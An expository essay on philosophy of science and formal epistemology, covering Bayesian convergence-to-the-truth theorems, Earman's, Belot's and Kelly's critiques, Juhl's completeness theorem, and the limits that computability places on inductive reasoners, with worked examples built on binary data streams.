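A posterior is a martingale, like the likelihood ratio in the proof about merging, so a person's expectation of her next posterior always equals her present one. For example, the Bayesian who divided her prior equally between endless zeros and a fair coin gives probability 0.75 to a first digit of 0 and 0.25 to a 1. A 0 would raise her posterior for "always zero" to 2/3, and a 1 would reduce it to 0. Her expected posterior is therefore 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5, which equals her prior.

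Doob showed that such a sequence must converge. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if H is true, and its price always equals the Bayesian's current posterior for H. A trader buys a ticket whenever the price is $0.30 or less, and sells it when the price next reaches $0.70 or more. Each completed round earns at least $0.40. An unfinished round can lose at most $0.30, because the price never falls below zero.

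The Bayesian considers every one of these trades fair, so she expects the trader to make no profit on average. The expected number of completed rounds, multiplied by $0.40, therefore cannot exceed $0.30, so that number is at most 0.75. It would be infinite if she gave any positive probability to endless swings between 0.3 and 0.7, so she gives them probability zero. The same argument works for every other pair of prices, and by countable additivity she is certain that the price settles down to a limit.

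We still have to show that the limit is the truth value of H. Suppose Petra has the uniform prior over biases, and H is the claim that the proportion of ones approaches a value above one half. No finite run of digits entails H or its denial, but a claim about finitely many digits can approximate H. Under her prior, "more than half of the first 100 digits are ones" differs from H in truth value with probability about 0.04, which falls to about 0.004 with 10,000 digits. Any hypothesis whose truth value the complete stream determines can be approximated as closely as one likes by a claim about finitely many digits.

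Once Petra has seen the 10,000 digits, her posterior for the finite claim is exactly 1 or 0. Her posterior for H can differ from this by no more than her probability that the two claims differ in truth value, which is 0.004 on average. So from then on, she expects her posterior for H to be within 0.008 of H's truth value on average. Longer runs of digits bring this bound as close to zero as one likes, so the limit of her posterior must almost surely equal H's truth value.

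### What the tosses leave alone

The argument fails if the stream doesn't settle H, because then no finite claim about the data need come close to H. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) gives a deliberately silly example in which a coin favours one side by two to one. Someone who hears only the results of the tosses has to say which side it favours and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter.

Suppose she thinks the coin's denomination is independent of its bias, and gives the three possible denominations probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Any series of results is then as probable with a nickel as with a quarter. After a million tosses she will almost certainly know the bias, but her probabilities for the denomination will still be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

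If she thought the coin's bias and denomination were connected, she would learn something about the denomination from the tosses, but not enough to be certain of it. Say she gives "quarter" probability 0.4 if the coin favours heads and 0.1 if it favours tails. Once the tosses reveal a bias towards heads, her probability for "quarter" is 0.4, and further tosses won't change it. Her posterior still converges, since it is a martingale, but not to 0 or 1.

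Strictly speaking, the stream does not determine even the bias, since a coin that favours heads could land tails forever. But the favoured side almost surely comes up more often in the long run, which is enough for the theorem.

### Earman's critique

In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), the philosopher of science John Earman accepts these theorems but denies that they show scientific opinion to be objective. His case, most of it in chapter 6, rests on four premises:

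- Rival theories may make the same predictions, and then no evidence separates them.
- A person's certainty of reaching the truth is certainty according to her own prior.
- Two people are sure to reach the same answer only if their priors already agree about what has probability zero.
- The theorems set no date by which anyone's opinion will be close to the truth.

Theories that no evidence can distinguish are like Belot's nickel and quarter. Glymour constructs such theories by taking a theory and replacing one of its unobserved quantities, wherever it occurs, with a combination of new ones. For example, "force" might become the sum of two quantities that no experiment can measure separately. If the original theory entails the evidence, the new one does too, so the evidence doesn't change the odds between them.

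Statisticians call this problem nonidentifiability. Belot cites work on reconstructing evolutionary trees when different sites in a sequence evolve at different rates. Gaifman and Snir's theorem doesn't apply to such cases, because the evidence sentences don't separate the possible worlds.

A Bayesian can reply that she never expected to learn the answer. In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, Huttegger stresses that the theorem covers only questions that the observations settle, and that Bayesians do not think they will always converge to the truth. This is correct, so the theorem doesn't commit Bayesians to overconfidence about unobservable matters. But this doesn't solve Earman's problem, because people who find Bayesianism too subjective are worried precisely about priors that no data can correct.

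The premise about internal certainty goes back to Glymour. Savage had written that a person with abundant data is "almost certain to become highly convinced of the truth". Glymour considered this a little misleading, because "almost certain" refers to a Bayesian's degrees of belief. Savage proved that a Bayesian is certain that a Bayesian will come to believe the truth. Glymour thought this may reassure existing Bayesians but is "hardly grounds for conversion". He also agreed with the philosopher of science Mary Hesse that the theorem's assumptions do not hold even approximately in real research.

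An outsider can learn little from this kind of certainty. If Petra is certain that a coin's bias is 0.5 and Quentin is certain that it is 0.6, each is certain of having the truth about the long-run proportion of heads, and at least one is wrong. The theorems on merging do not cover this pair, and neither does Gaifman and Snir's result on agreement, which also requires that two people give probability zero to the same things.

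Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, identifies when a Bayesian's posteriors converge without exception, rather than almost surely, for every claim she has an opinion about. They do so exactly when the prior probabilities of the propositions she learns stay above some fixed positive number. If she observes one digit at a time, her prior must therefore give the actual stream a positive probability. No prior can do this for more than countably many streams.

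Suppose someone is certain that a coin is fair but sees only zeros. Her prior probabilities for the runs she observes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, approaching zero. Let H be the claim that the first 1 occurs among digits 21 to 30, 41 to 50, 61 to 70, and so on. After 20 zeros, her posterior for H is 0.999, because she is almost certain that a 1 will turn up in the next ten tosses. It is 0.001 after 30 zeros and 0.999 again after 40, and it never converges. The trader in Doob's argument would earn almost a dollar every twenty digits.

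To exclude all such cases, a Bayesian would have to give every event she considers possible a probability above some fixed positive number. Nielsen calls this strong regularity and expects many people to find it unacceptable. No prior can satisfy it when there are infinitely many possible streams. He suggests that Bayesians may prefer to give up the claim to objectivity.

### Are the exceptions real possibilities?

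Belot considers it arrogant to give the exceptional streams probability zero. Huttegger replies that nobody ever observes an infinite stream. It is a convenient idealization of a very long finite stream when there is no upper limit on the number of observations. For questions about the first n digits, a person who has seen all n gives every answer probability 1 or 0, so there are no exceptional streams.

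Finite data cannot reveal an exception in the infinite case either. Suppose the question is, for example, whether only finitely many ones will occur, and the prior gives every finite run of digits a positive probability. Every finite run then begins some streams on which the person succeeds and others on which she fails, so she can never tell which kind she is observing.

Huttegger makes this precise with a construction that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1948. It treats events, not individual streams, as basic, and counts two events as the same if the prior gives probability zero to one occurring without the other. For example, "the stream begins with 110" and "the stream begins with 110 but does not continue with zeros for ever" become one event, provided the prior gives the excluded stream probability zero. No finite observation could tell them apart. The failure set becomes the same as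 the impossible event, so convergence to the truth has no exceptions. Huttegger concedes that this may look like sweeping the failures "deeper under the carpet", but he argues that it follows from ignoring distinctions that no finite observation could make.

But the prior still determines which events count as the same. In Petra's version of the construction, "the proportion of heads approaches 0.5" is the certain event, and in Quentin's it is the impossible one, although no finite run of tosses can prove or refute it. Huttegger himself notes that such differences between people become larger in this framework.

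Replacing infinite claims with finite ones runs into the same difficulty. For the person who divided her prior between endless zeros and a fair coin, "the first ten digits are zeros" is an excellent substitute for "only finitely many ones occur", because she gives a probability of only about 0.0005 to one being true and the other false. Yet on the stream 1, 0, 0, 0, … the original claim is true and the substitute is false. Huttegger's reply therefore has some force against the complaint that Bayesians ignore streams they might observe, but it doesn't answer Glymour's point that the prior is being used to assess itself. Huttegger agrees that people should not overstate the value of these theorems, which rest on substantive assumptions about the learning situation.

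### How fast does the posterior approach the truth?

Earman's complaint about speed is strongest against the general theorem. In Savage's setting, a person can estimate how long she will have to wait. If she starts at even odds between a coin that favours heads two to one and a coin that favours tails two to one, she needs about 20 tosses before she can expect odds of 99 to 1 for the truth (averaging the logarithm of the odds). To distinguish a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair coin to the same standard, she needs about 23,000.

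Lévy's law still lets a Bayesian forecast how soon her posterior for any one hypothesis will settle near its truth value. The Bayesian with half her prior on endless zeros is 99.6% certain that her posterior for "always zero" will stay within 0.01 of its truth value from the seventh digit on. But other hypotheses may take far longer, and no single number of digits is enough for all of them. The 99.6% is also, again, calculated from her own prior.

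Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, ask when a computer could calculate the speed of convergence. They assume a prior whose probabilities a computer can approximate to any accuracy, and consider a person's estimates of certain quantities. These include the truth value of a hypothesis such as "at least one 1 will occur", which a program can verify by watching the stream, if the hypothesis also has a computable prior probability. They prove that her estimates of all these quantities converge to the truth on exactly the streams that are Schnorr random for her prior.

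In one example of failure, a dart lands on a square board, and at each stage the inquirer learns which quarter of the remaining square contains it. The hypothesis is that the dart landed in a certain polygon, edges included. Suppose it hits a corner of the polygon, at the point (0.75, 0.75). From the third stage on, the remaining square touches the polygon only at that point, so an inquirer with a uniform prior gives the hypothesis probability 0, although it is true. Approaching certainty in a falsehood, as this inquirer does, is the most severe of the five kinds of failure in *Deceptive Credences*. Huttegger and colleagues explain the failure by pointing out that the corner is not a random point.

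Bayesians may be suspected of arbitrarily assigning their failures to a set of probability zero. One proposed answer is that the exceptions are the streams that break some computably testable law of the person's own prior. This removes the arbitrariness, but the standard of randomness still comes from the prior. A stream of endless zeros, for example, is random for someone who has put half her prior on it but not for someone who is certain that the coin is fair.

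A rate of convergence, in their sense, is a function that takes a tolerance, such as 0.01, and returns a stage after which the estimate stays within that tolerance of the truth. Whether a computer can calculate one depends on the stream and on the quantity. If the stream is Schnorr random, a program that can read its digits can calculate a rate for each quantity described above. A program can do so without reading the digits if the stream is "computably dominated", meaning that every function computable with the stream's help eventually stays below some function computable without it.

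That condition is very restrictive. Donald Martin proved that a stream of fair coin tosses has probability zero of being computably dominated. It is an open question whether the other Schnorr random streams always have computable rates.

The results are worse for quantities whose expected values a computer can approximate only from below, with no way to determine how close the approximation is. Huttegger and colleagues prove that, for some priors, every stream that is random in a suitably strong sense has at least one such quantity with no computable rate of convergence. Their proof builds the halting problem, the question of which computer programs eventually stop, into the quantity.

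Even when a program for the rate exists, the inquirer may be unable to identify it. The person with half her prior on endless zeros faces this problem with the hypothesis that at least one 1 will occur. No single program gives correct rates for that hypothesis on every random stream, because it would have to output a deadline after reading finitely many zeros, and the first 1 might still come later.

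## Can conditioning fail where another method succeeds?

When a Bayesian never reaches the truth on some data stream, Kelly thinks the right question is whether another method could have done better. He borrows from theoretical computer science the idea that a procedure is justified by a proof that no other procedure could do better. If every binary stream is possible, no method can decide whether the stream contains only finitely many ones, so by this standard a Bayesian who fails to decide it has done nothing wrong. Her failure does count against her when another method can solve the same problem on every stream.

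### A simple rule against a prior

Someone who is certain that a coin is fair gives "always zero" probability 0, however many zeros she sees. But a rule that answers "always zero" until a 1 appears, and "not always zero" from then on, eventually gives the correct answer on every stream.

The Bayesian's defence is that the stream on which she fails has probability zero. Kelly rejects this defence in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996). Events of probability zero can happen, so the actual stream may be one on which she fails. She considers the set of such streams negligible because her prior gives it probability zero, but that prior is part of the method being evaluated. A prior split equally between endless zeros and a fair coin would give the same set probability 1/2. Kelly, Schulte and Juhl (1997) raise the same objection in *Learning Theory and the Philosophy of Science*, as part of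 a wider comparison of formal learning theory with other approaches to induction.

In general, learning theorists also ignore some streams, namely those outside their background knowledge K, and a Bayesian might point this out in reply. But here K contains every binary stream, so the simple rule succeeds on all of them.

A less extreme prior would handle this question, but no prior handles every question of this kind. Any prior gives probability zero to some stream x, because it can give positive probability to only countably many streams. A rule can decide whether the actual stream is x by answering "yes" until a digit differs from x, and "no" from then on. But the Bayesian's posterior for "yes" stays at 0 even if the stream is x.

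Learning theorists have no universal method either. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets 2016) proves that a solvable question has at most countably many answers, and the question "which stream is the actual one?" has uncountably many. But a learning theorist can use a separate rule for each question, while a Bayesian has to answer all of them from one prior.

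### Does probability zero matter in science?

In his review of Kelly's book, Suppes objects that most statisticians think a result that holds with probability one is as close to certainty as anyone can expect in the real world. He finds no really interesting scientific example to support Kelly's demand for more, and he doubts that any exist. He thinks most physicists would take a concern with such matters as evidence of bad methodology, or as something to joke about.

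The strength of this objection depends on where the probabilities come from. If a pollster draws names with a well-tested random device, the probability of a misleading sample depends on the device, which other people can examine. Everyone then has reason to ignore an event to which the device gives probability zero. A personal prior over data streams is not backed by such a device, and someone who is certain that the data come from a fair coin may in fact be watching the output of a clock.

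The exceptional streams include some that follow a simple rule, such as all zeros or 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which have probability zero under many priors that treat the data as random. Scientists spend much of their time looking for simple rules, so they would want a method to work on these streams.

Suppes is right, though, that Kelly's case rests on abstract examples. The book contains no systematic analysis of an actual scientific inference, and Suppes reports that Kelly is open about how far his theory is from scientific practice. The next example is no closer to practice, but it answers another defence of the Bayesian, that only a dogmatic prior could fail so badly.

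### Two open-minded priors

Let H be the hypothesis that only finitely many ones will occur. The rule "say H when the latest digit is 0" verifies H in the limit. Suppose Petra has prior A and Quentin has prior B, both invented for this comparison.

- Prior A puts probability 1/2 on a fair coin and 1/2 on streams in which the ones run out. Within that second half, the number of ones is k with probability 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. The gap from each 1 to the next (or from the start of the stream to the first 1) is g digits with probability 6/(π²g²), independently of the other gaps. After the last 1, there are zeros for ever.
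- Prior B describes a process that can stop for good after any 1, or before the first. It stops after the kth one with probability 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾, and only zeros follow. Otherwise it tosses a fair coin until the next 1 appears, and then it may stop again.

Neither person is dogmatic in any obvious way. Both give every finite run of digits a positive probability. Petra initially gives H a probability of 0.5, and she gives a probability of 0.40 to the first digit being a 1. Quentin's probabilities are 0.42 and 0.375.

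Suppose the ones occur at the square numbers, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on. There are infinitely many of them, so H is false. When the fifth 1 arrives at digit 25, the probability of the data so far under the fair coin is 2⁻²⁵, or about 3.0 × 10⁻⁸. In the other half of Petra's prior, the probability of at least five ones is 1/32, and the probability of gaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 is about 9.3 × 10⁻⁸, so the data have a probability of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁹. The two halves started with equal weight, so her odds for H are now about 0.0975 to 1, and her posterior is 0.09.

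Each further 1 multiplies Petra's odds by 2ᵍ × 0.304/g², where g is the gap before it. (0.304 is half of 6/π², because the second half of her prior always assigns an even chance to no further 1 coming.) This factor is 5.1 for the gap of 11 before digit 36 and 14.7 for the gap of 13 before digit 49. As the gaps lengthen, 2ᵍ grows much faster than g², so her odds increase without limit. The zeros between the ones also raise her posterior, so its low points come just after each 1.

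| Latest 1 at digit | Petra's posterior for H | Quentin's posterior for H |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.016 |
| 36 | 0.33 | 0.008 |
| 49 | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.99999995 | 0.0005 |

Petra therefore becomes certain that the ones will run out, even though they continue forever. Since she converges to H when it is false, conditioning on prior A does not verify H in the limit.

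Just after the mth one, Quentin's posterior is his probability that the process will stop at that point or later, which depends only on m. This probability is at most 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺²⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺³⁾ + … = 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾. So if the ones never run out, his posterior keeps returning to values ever closer to 0, wherever the ones fall. If they do run out, each additional zero roughly doubles his odds that the process has stopped, and his posterior approaches 1. It converges to 1 exactly when H is true, so conditioning on prior B verifies H in the limit on every stream.

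That does not mean that Quentin settles on the right answer. On the stream of squares, his posterior for H climbs to 0.992 just before digit 100, falls to 0.0005 when the 1 arrives, and keeps swinging like this forever. Petra even does better on some streams. Suppose a 1 comes every third digit, except that m + 10 zeros follow the mth 1 when m is 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Her posterior for H then falls to 0 and stays near it, while Quentin's returns to about 0.996 during each of the long runs of zeros. Verification in the limit permits such swings when H is false, but it forbids settling on H, which Petra does on some streams and Quentin never does.

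She makes this mistake because she has no hypothesis on which the gaps are long and the ones continue. The fair coin makes long gaps very improbable, so when she sees them she shifts probability to the other half of her prior, which allows for long gaps but also makes the ones certain to run out.

For the same reason, she goes wrong on a much simpler stream, with a 1 at every eighth digit. A gap of eight has a probability of 1/256, or 0.0039, under the coin and 0.0047 under the other half of her prior, taking into account the chance that no further 1 will come. Her odds for H therefore grow by a factor of about 1.2 with every 1. After twenty ones, she is 98% sure that they will run out. Quentin's posterior on this stream goes to 0 and stays there.

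### Agreement without reliability

Petra and Quentin satisfy the conditions of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem in both directions. Each gives a positive probability to every stream with finitely many ones, and there are countably many such streams. For any set of streams with infinitely many ones, Petra's probability is 0.5 times the fair coin's and Quentin's is 0.578 times the fair coin's. They therefore agree about which events have probability zero, and each is certain that their opinions will merge.

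Petra's and Quentin's probabilities do not merge on the stream of squares. After the 1 at digit 100, Petra gives H a probability of 0.99999995 and Quentin gives it 0.0005. The theorem permits this because both gave the stream probability zero. They would belong to the same scientific community by Earman's standard, which is agreement about what has probability zero, yet only one of them has a method that verifies H.

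A small change to Petra's prior would be enough. Suppose she moves 1% of it to a process that has the same distribution of gaps but never runs out of ones. After m ones, her odds for H are then at most 49.5 × 2⁻ᵐ, whatever the gaps have been. This bound is below 0.05 after ten ones and goes to 0 as more arrive. If the ones run out, her posterior for H still approaches 1, because she gives every such stream a positive probability. With the new prior, conditioning therefore verifies H on every stream.

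But nothing in prior A would lead her to make this change. She was already certain of reaching the truth about H, and she gave probability zero to the streams on which the extra 1% would help. To see the problem, she has to check what her posterior does on each individual stream, which is how learning theorists evaluate a method.

### Juhl's completeness theorem

Prior B suggests that a Bayesian need not be less reliable than other inquirers. Earman conjectured in *Bayes or Bust?* that if any method is reliable for a problem, then some method that works by Bayesian updating is too. In *Bayesianism and Reliable Scientific Inquiry* (1993), Juhl proved that, for reasoners without computational limits, any solvable problem of a certain general type can be solved by conditioning from at least one prior, though not from every prior. He later called this the Bayesian Completeness Theorem. According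 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his proof covers only problems with two possible data items, such as a green emerald and a blue one, and the general case is still open.

The version of Goodman's riddle in which emeralds may turn from green to blue once illustrates both halves of the theorem. Suppose someone gives "all green" probability 0.01. She divides the remaining 0.99 among the possible positions of the first blue emerald, with half of it on the first emerald, a quarter on the second, and so on. After ten green emeralds, her odds for "all green" are 0.01 to 0.99/1,024, so her posterior is 0.91. It approaches 1 if every later emerald is green. If a blue one appears, she knows at once which hypothesis is true. Her prior therefore solves the problem, even though it makes "all green" very unlikely.

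Now suppose she gives "all green" probability 0. However many green emeralds she has seen, she expects the next to be blue with probability 1/2, and she never accepts that they are all green. The problem has countably many possible streams, so she would have solved it with a prior that gives each of them positive probability. She fails only on the all-green stream, the only one to which her prior gives probability 0.

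The failure of prior A shows that, when there are uncountably many streams, giving a positive probability to each answer and each finite run of digits is not enough to guarantee success. This makes Juhl's result useful, because it shows that the rules of probability do not themselves prevent a reasoner from solving problems of the type he considers.

### Conditioning without probabilities

Baltag and colleagues prove a related theorem about people who rank possibilities by plausibility instead of assigning them numerical probabilities. When such people receive data, they discard the possibilities that the data rule out and believe whatever holds in all the most plausible ones that remain. This method satisfies the AGM axioms for rational belief change, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. Baltag and colleagues show that for every solvable problem,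 some ranking allows this method to solve it. The theorem is not restricted to two data items, but it has two conditions.

The first is that the person may have to think about more than the question asks. Konstantin Genin gave an abstract example, which we can illustrate with animals. An observer wants to know an animal's sex. She can see whether it is a bird or a frog, and if it ever calls, she will eventually hear it. Only the female birds sing, and only the male frogs croak.

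If she ranks "male" above "female", she will always wrongly believe that a silent frog is male. If she ranks "female" above "male", she will always be wrong about a silent bird, and if she ranks them equally, she will never form an opinion about either. But she can solve the problem by ranking animals that stay silent above animals that call. She then believes that the bird is male and the frog is female until she hears a call.

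The other condition is that some rankings must have no most plausible possibility. For example, suppose an inquirer wants to know how many coins a jar holds but receives only upper bounds, such as "at most 40". Every true bound eventually arrives or follows from one that has. She should believe that the jar holds as many coins as the bounds allow. To do this by ranking, she must regard every number as less plausible than the next one up. Before the first bound arrives, she therefore believes, for each number, that the jar holds more coins than that. These beliefs cannot all be true, since the jar holds some definite number. Baltag and colleagues describe such occasional inconsistencies as unavoidable for a method that can solve every solvable problem.

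Countably additive probabilities cannot reproduce this ranking. If the jar holds k coins, the sharpest bound she will ever receive is "at most k". Her posterior probability for the true number can then exceed one half for every k only if she gives each number a higher prior probability than all the smaller numbers together. Zero coins must have some positive probability, and every other number would be at least as probable, so the probabilities would sum to infinity. A Bayesian who also had opinions about when the various bounds would arrive could use their timing as further evidence. So the theorem about rankings does not by itself extend Juhl's theorem to problems with more than two data items.

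### What the theorem gives a Bayesian

Juhl's theorem can serve as a defence of Bayesian reasoning because it shows that, at least for problems of the type Juhl considers, conditioning does not prevent a person from reaching the truth on every allowed stream. If her prior fails, another would have succeeded, so she need not abandon probabilities for some other kind of rule.

Juhl took his results to show the "inadequacy of the subjective Bayesian norms for scientific methodology". Subjective Bayesians ask only that people have coherent probabilities and update by conditioning. Reliable and unreliable priors both meet these requirements, so the requirements give no reason to prefer a reliable prior.

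These two conclusions are compatible, but the critical one matters more to someone who already has a prior. The theorem shows that a good prior exists, but not whether hers is one. Petra can find out by working through the streams on which H is true and those on which it is false, as we did above, but not by checking that she is coherent, calculating her own probability of success, or noting that she will almost surely agree with Quentin. Once she has worked through the streams, she knows enough to write down the simple rule about the latest digit, which verifies H without any prior.

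Unlike the rule, a prior still gives her probabilities for the next digit and for everything else in the stream. If she needs these for decisions, it makes sense to look for a prior that also succeeds on the question she cares about.

### Choosing a prior for its reliability

Juhl (1996), in *Objectively reliable subjective probabilities*, proposes that if some method succeeds in reaching the truth in a given situation, we ought to use a prior that also succeeds there, if one exists. Under this proposal, someone who wants to verify H would not use Petra's prior, and someone investigating emeralds would not use the prior that gives "all green" probability 0. The proposal doesn't cover problems that no method can solve.

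Juhl compares his proposal with two better-known ways of restricting priors. One is to "leave the door ajar", which in its simplest form means not giving probability zero to a hypothesis that might be true. Petra gave nonzero probability to both H and its denial, and she still converged to a falsehood. The other is to maximize entropy, which means spreading probability as evenly as one's information allows. With no information about a binary stream, this gives each of the 2ⁿ possible runs of the first n digits the same probability, which is the fair-coin prior that fails on "always zero".

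Juhl's condition does better on these examples because it requires success directly, but it applies to one problem at a time. The prior that puts half its probability on endless zeros and half on a fair coin solves "always zero" but does not verify H. No prior solves every solvable problem when all binary streams are possible, as the argument about the stream x showed. Someone who follows Juhl's advice must therefore decide which questions matter to her before she chooses a prior.

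A subjective Bayesian can also object that people don't choose their priors. A prior is supposed to express what someone thinks, and Petra thinks that the first digit will be a 1 with probability 0.40. If she adopts Quentin's 0.375 instead, she expects her forecast to be slightly less accurate, with an expected squared error about 0.0007 higher. She gains success on a set of streams, but she gives that set probability zero, so the gain adds nothing to her expected accuracy.

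Juhl proved a result in 1993 that bears on this objection: ideally rational people do not have to disregard failure on sets to which they give probability zero. So if two methods have equal expected value for Petra, she can consistently prefer the one that fails on fewer streams. But a subjective Bayesian can still refuse to give up any expected accuracy for greater reliability. The disagreement is then about whether reliability is a goal in its own right or matters only to the extent that one expects, given one's prior, to benefit from it.

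Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, takes the first view. He starts from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it tends to be true across relevantly similar situations, and extends it to priors. To show what coherence allows, he describes "irrational Ira", whose probabilities obey all the rules but who is certain that the moon is made of green cheese. Beddor points out that standard arguments for those rules show how to do best by one's own probabilities, which may be highly unreliable. He writes that nobody has applied the reliabilist approach to priors before, but Juhl's proposal of thirty years earlier is at least closely related.

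The two proposals measure reliability differently. Beddor scores a probability for a claim by its average accuracy over a set of similar situations, where accuracy in each situation can be 1 minus the squared distance from the truth. He shows that the best probability is the fraction of those situations in which the claim is true. Suppose "always zero" is true in one of 1,000 similar situations. The best prior probability for it is 0.001, which scores 0.999001, while a prior of 0 scores 0.999. The scores differ by only 0.000001, although someone who starts at 0 can never learn the truth in the one situation where the zeros continue forever. A prior of 0 fails Juhl's standard, which requires success on every allowed stream.

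On the other hand, a standard based on average accuracy across situations constrains what people believe now somewhat, unlike one that requires only success in the limit. Someone who gives "all green" a probability of one in a billion satisfies Juhl's condition, even though she needs to see about thirty green emeralds to reach even odds. Beddor would judge her prior by its accuracy in situations like ours, where emeralds are green, and would therefore count the low probability against her.

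Both proposals also depend on something outside the prior. Beddor's depends on which situations are similar to the actual one, and a person may not be able to discover this. He considers a demon who makes Ira's absurd opinions true in all nearby situations, and leaves open whether those opinions would then be justified. Juhl's proposal depends on the set K of allowed streams. If an emerald collector wrongly assumes that the colour changes at most once, a prior that succeeds on every stream in K may fail on the actual one.

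## What changes when the reasoner must be computable?

Juhl's theorem, that some prior solves each solvable problem of his type, allows a reasoner to use any function from data to verdicts, even one that no computer program could calculate. People and machines cannot use every such function. A method is computable if some program can return its verdict on any finite run of data after finitely many steps. A data stream is computable if some program can return its nth digit for every n. Endless zeros, the alternating stream 0, 1, 0, 1, … and the binary digits of π are all computable.

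There are only countably many programs, and so only countably many computable streams. An ideal Bayesian who knows that her stream is computable can therefore give every candidate a positive probability. As the data rule out the false candidates, her posterior for the true one approaches 1, and so does her probability for the digit that comes next. Putnam proved in 1963 that no computable method can predict this well on every computable stream.

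### Putnam's diagonal argument

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version of the proof. Take any computable rule that assigns probabilities to the next digit, and use it to build a stream:

1. Calculate the rule's probabilities for the first digit, and choose a digit to which it gives at most 1/2. If there is a tie, choose 0.
2. Give the rule that digit as data, calculate its probabilities for the second digit, and choose in the same way.
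3. Continue like this for ever.

For any computable rule that assigns rational probabilities to the next binary digit, we can construct a stream that the rule fails to predict. At each step, we compute the rule's probabilities and choose a digit whose probability is at most 1/2. The rule therefore never gives the digit that comes next a probability above 1/2. These steps form a program, so the stream is computable, and anyone who runs the program can predict every digit.

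Laplace's rule of succession, for example, gives the next digit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1 after k ones in n digits. Suppose each digit is 1 if the rule gives 1 a probability below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The probability starts at 1/2, so the first digit is 0. It then falls to 1/3, so the second digit is 1. That returns it to 1/2, so the third digit is 0. The probability is then 2/5, so the fourth digit is 1. The stream is 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and someone who always predicts the opposite of the last digit is right from the second digit on. Someone who uses Laplace's rule to guess the more probable digit, and guesses 1 when there is a tie, is wrong every time.

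Belot points out in *Objectivity and Bias* that Bayesians with a flat prior over the coin's bias follow Laplace's rule. Petra had such a prior, and she and Quentin never learned the pattern in the alternating stream.

Petra could add the missing pattern to her prior by putting half her probability on the alternating stream and half on the uniform prior. She would then assign probability 0.75 to the first digit being 0, so the construction makes it a 1. This rules out the alternating stream and leaves her with Laplace's rule. The new stream is 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which is as simple as the old one. Each time she repairs her prior, the construction produces a new stream on which the repaired prior fails.

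Ties cause a small technical difficulty, because a program that can only approximate a probability may never be able to confirm that it is exactly 1/2. Belot proves in *Mechanical Turkeys* that for any computable prior, there are computable numbers arbitrarily close to 1/2 that the prior never assigns as the probability of the next digit. The construction can use one of these numbers as its threshold instead of 1/2.

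Putnam was criticizing Carnap's inductive logic. He took Carnap to want a universal method of inference that would eventually detect every computable pattern and that a person or machine could carry out. Putnam showed that no method can have both properties. His argument doesn't depend on priors or conditioning, so it also applies to non-Bayesian rules. Kelly counts a failure against a method only if another method could have succeeded, so by his standard the argument is not an objection to Bayesians in particular.

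The construction requires the rule to give an answer for every finite run of data. A program that sometimes runs forever without answering still can't learn to predict every computable stream, but Karlis Podnieks showed in 1975 that one such program has an error rate that goes to zero on all of them. After n digits, it runs roughly the first log₂ n programs on a fixed list, searching for one that reproduces the data so far and gives a further digit. After a million digits, it has tried about 20 programs, and it has made at most about 20 false predictions because it never reuses a program that has led to one.

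### The cost of always having a probability

A Bayesian has to give an answer after every run of data she considers possible, because her prior implies a probability for the next digit. Belot uses an example from the 1970s to show why this is a disadvantage. In the example, every program has a number, and a stream is self-describing if the number of zeros before its first 1 is the number of a program that computes the whole stream. For instance, program 57 computes any self-describing stream that begins with 57 zeros and a 1.

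A simple rule for predicting these streams is to guess 0 until a 1 appears, count the zeros, and then run the program numbered by that count to predict the rest. On any self-describing stream, this rule makes just one mistake, at the first 1. On other streams, the program may run forever, in which case the rule stops making predictions.

No computable predictor that always answers can learn all the self-describing streams. For any such predictor and each number k, we can define a stream that starts with k zeros and a 1, and in which every later digit is the opposite of the digit the predictor predicts. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that for some k, program k computes the stream defined for k. That stream is therefore self-describing, and the predictor is wrong about every digit after the first 1.

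The same limit applies to a computable Bayesian, whose probability for the correct next digit cannot approach 1 on every self-describing stream. If it did, we could pick a threshold between 1/2 and 1 that none of her probabilities equals, and predict 0 whenever her probability for 0 was above it and 1 otherwise. This predictor would always answer, and on every self-describing stream its predictions would all be correct from some point on, which is impossible.

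She can still succeed in a weaker sense. Belot shows that for any computable predictor, including one that sometimes gives no output, some computable prior assigns probability above 1/2 to each digit the predictor outputs. Her probability stays at 1/2 while the predictor's program is running. If the program outputs a digit after three steps, her probability for that digit rises to 0.5001, and if it takes longer, the rise is even smaller. She therefore favours the right digit after the first 1 on every self-describing stream, but a probability of 0.5001 is of little use in deciding how much to bet.

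Choosing a different computable prior doesn't avoid this problem. For any computable prior and any margin around 1/2, however small, there is a self-describing stream on which the prior either keeps favouring wrong digits or gives probabilities within the margin infinitely often. Belot also proves that a computable prior that comes to favour the right digit on all of these streams can't give probability 1 to the stream being computable. So to succeed on all of them, a reasoner who knows that a computer is producing her data has to leave this out of her prior.

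These examples depend on a trick, since each stream contains the number of its own program. Belot replies that predictors that sometimes give no prediction can have an advantage without this trick. Podnieks's program achieves its low error rate on every computable stream, while no predictor that always gives a prediction can even do better than chance on all of them.

### Problems that only non-Bayesian machines solve

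Gold's original task was to name a program that computes the stream, rather than predict the next digit. The self-describing streams are easy in this task too, because a learner can count the zeros and name the program that has that number without running it.

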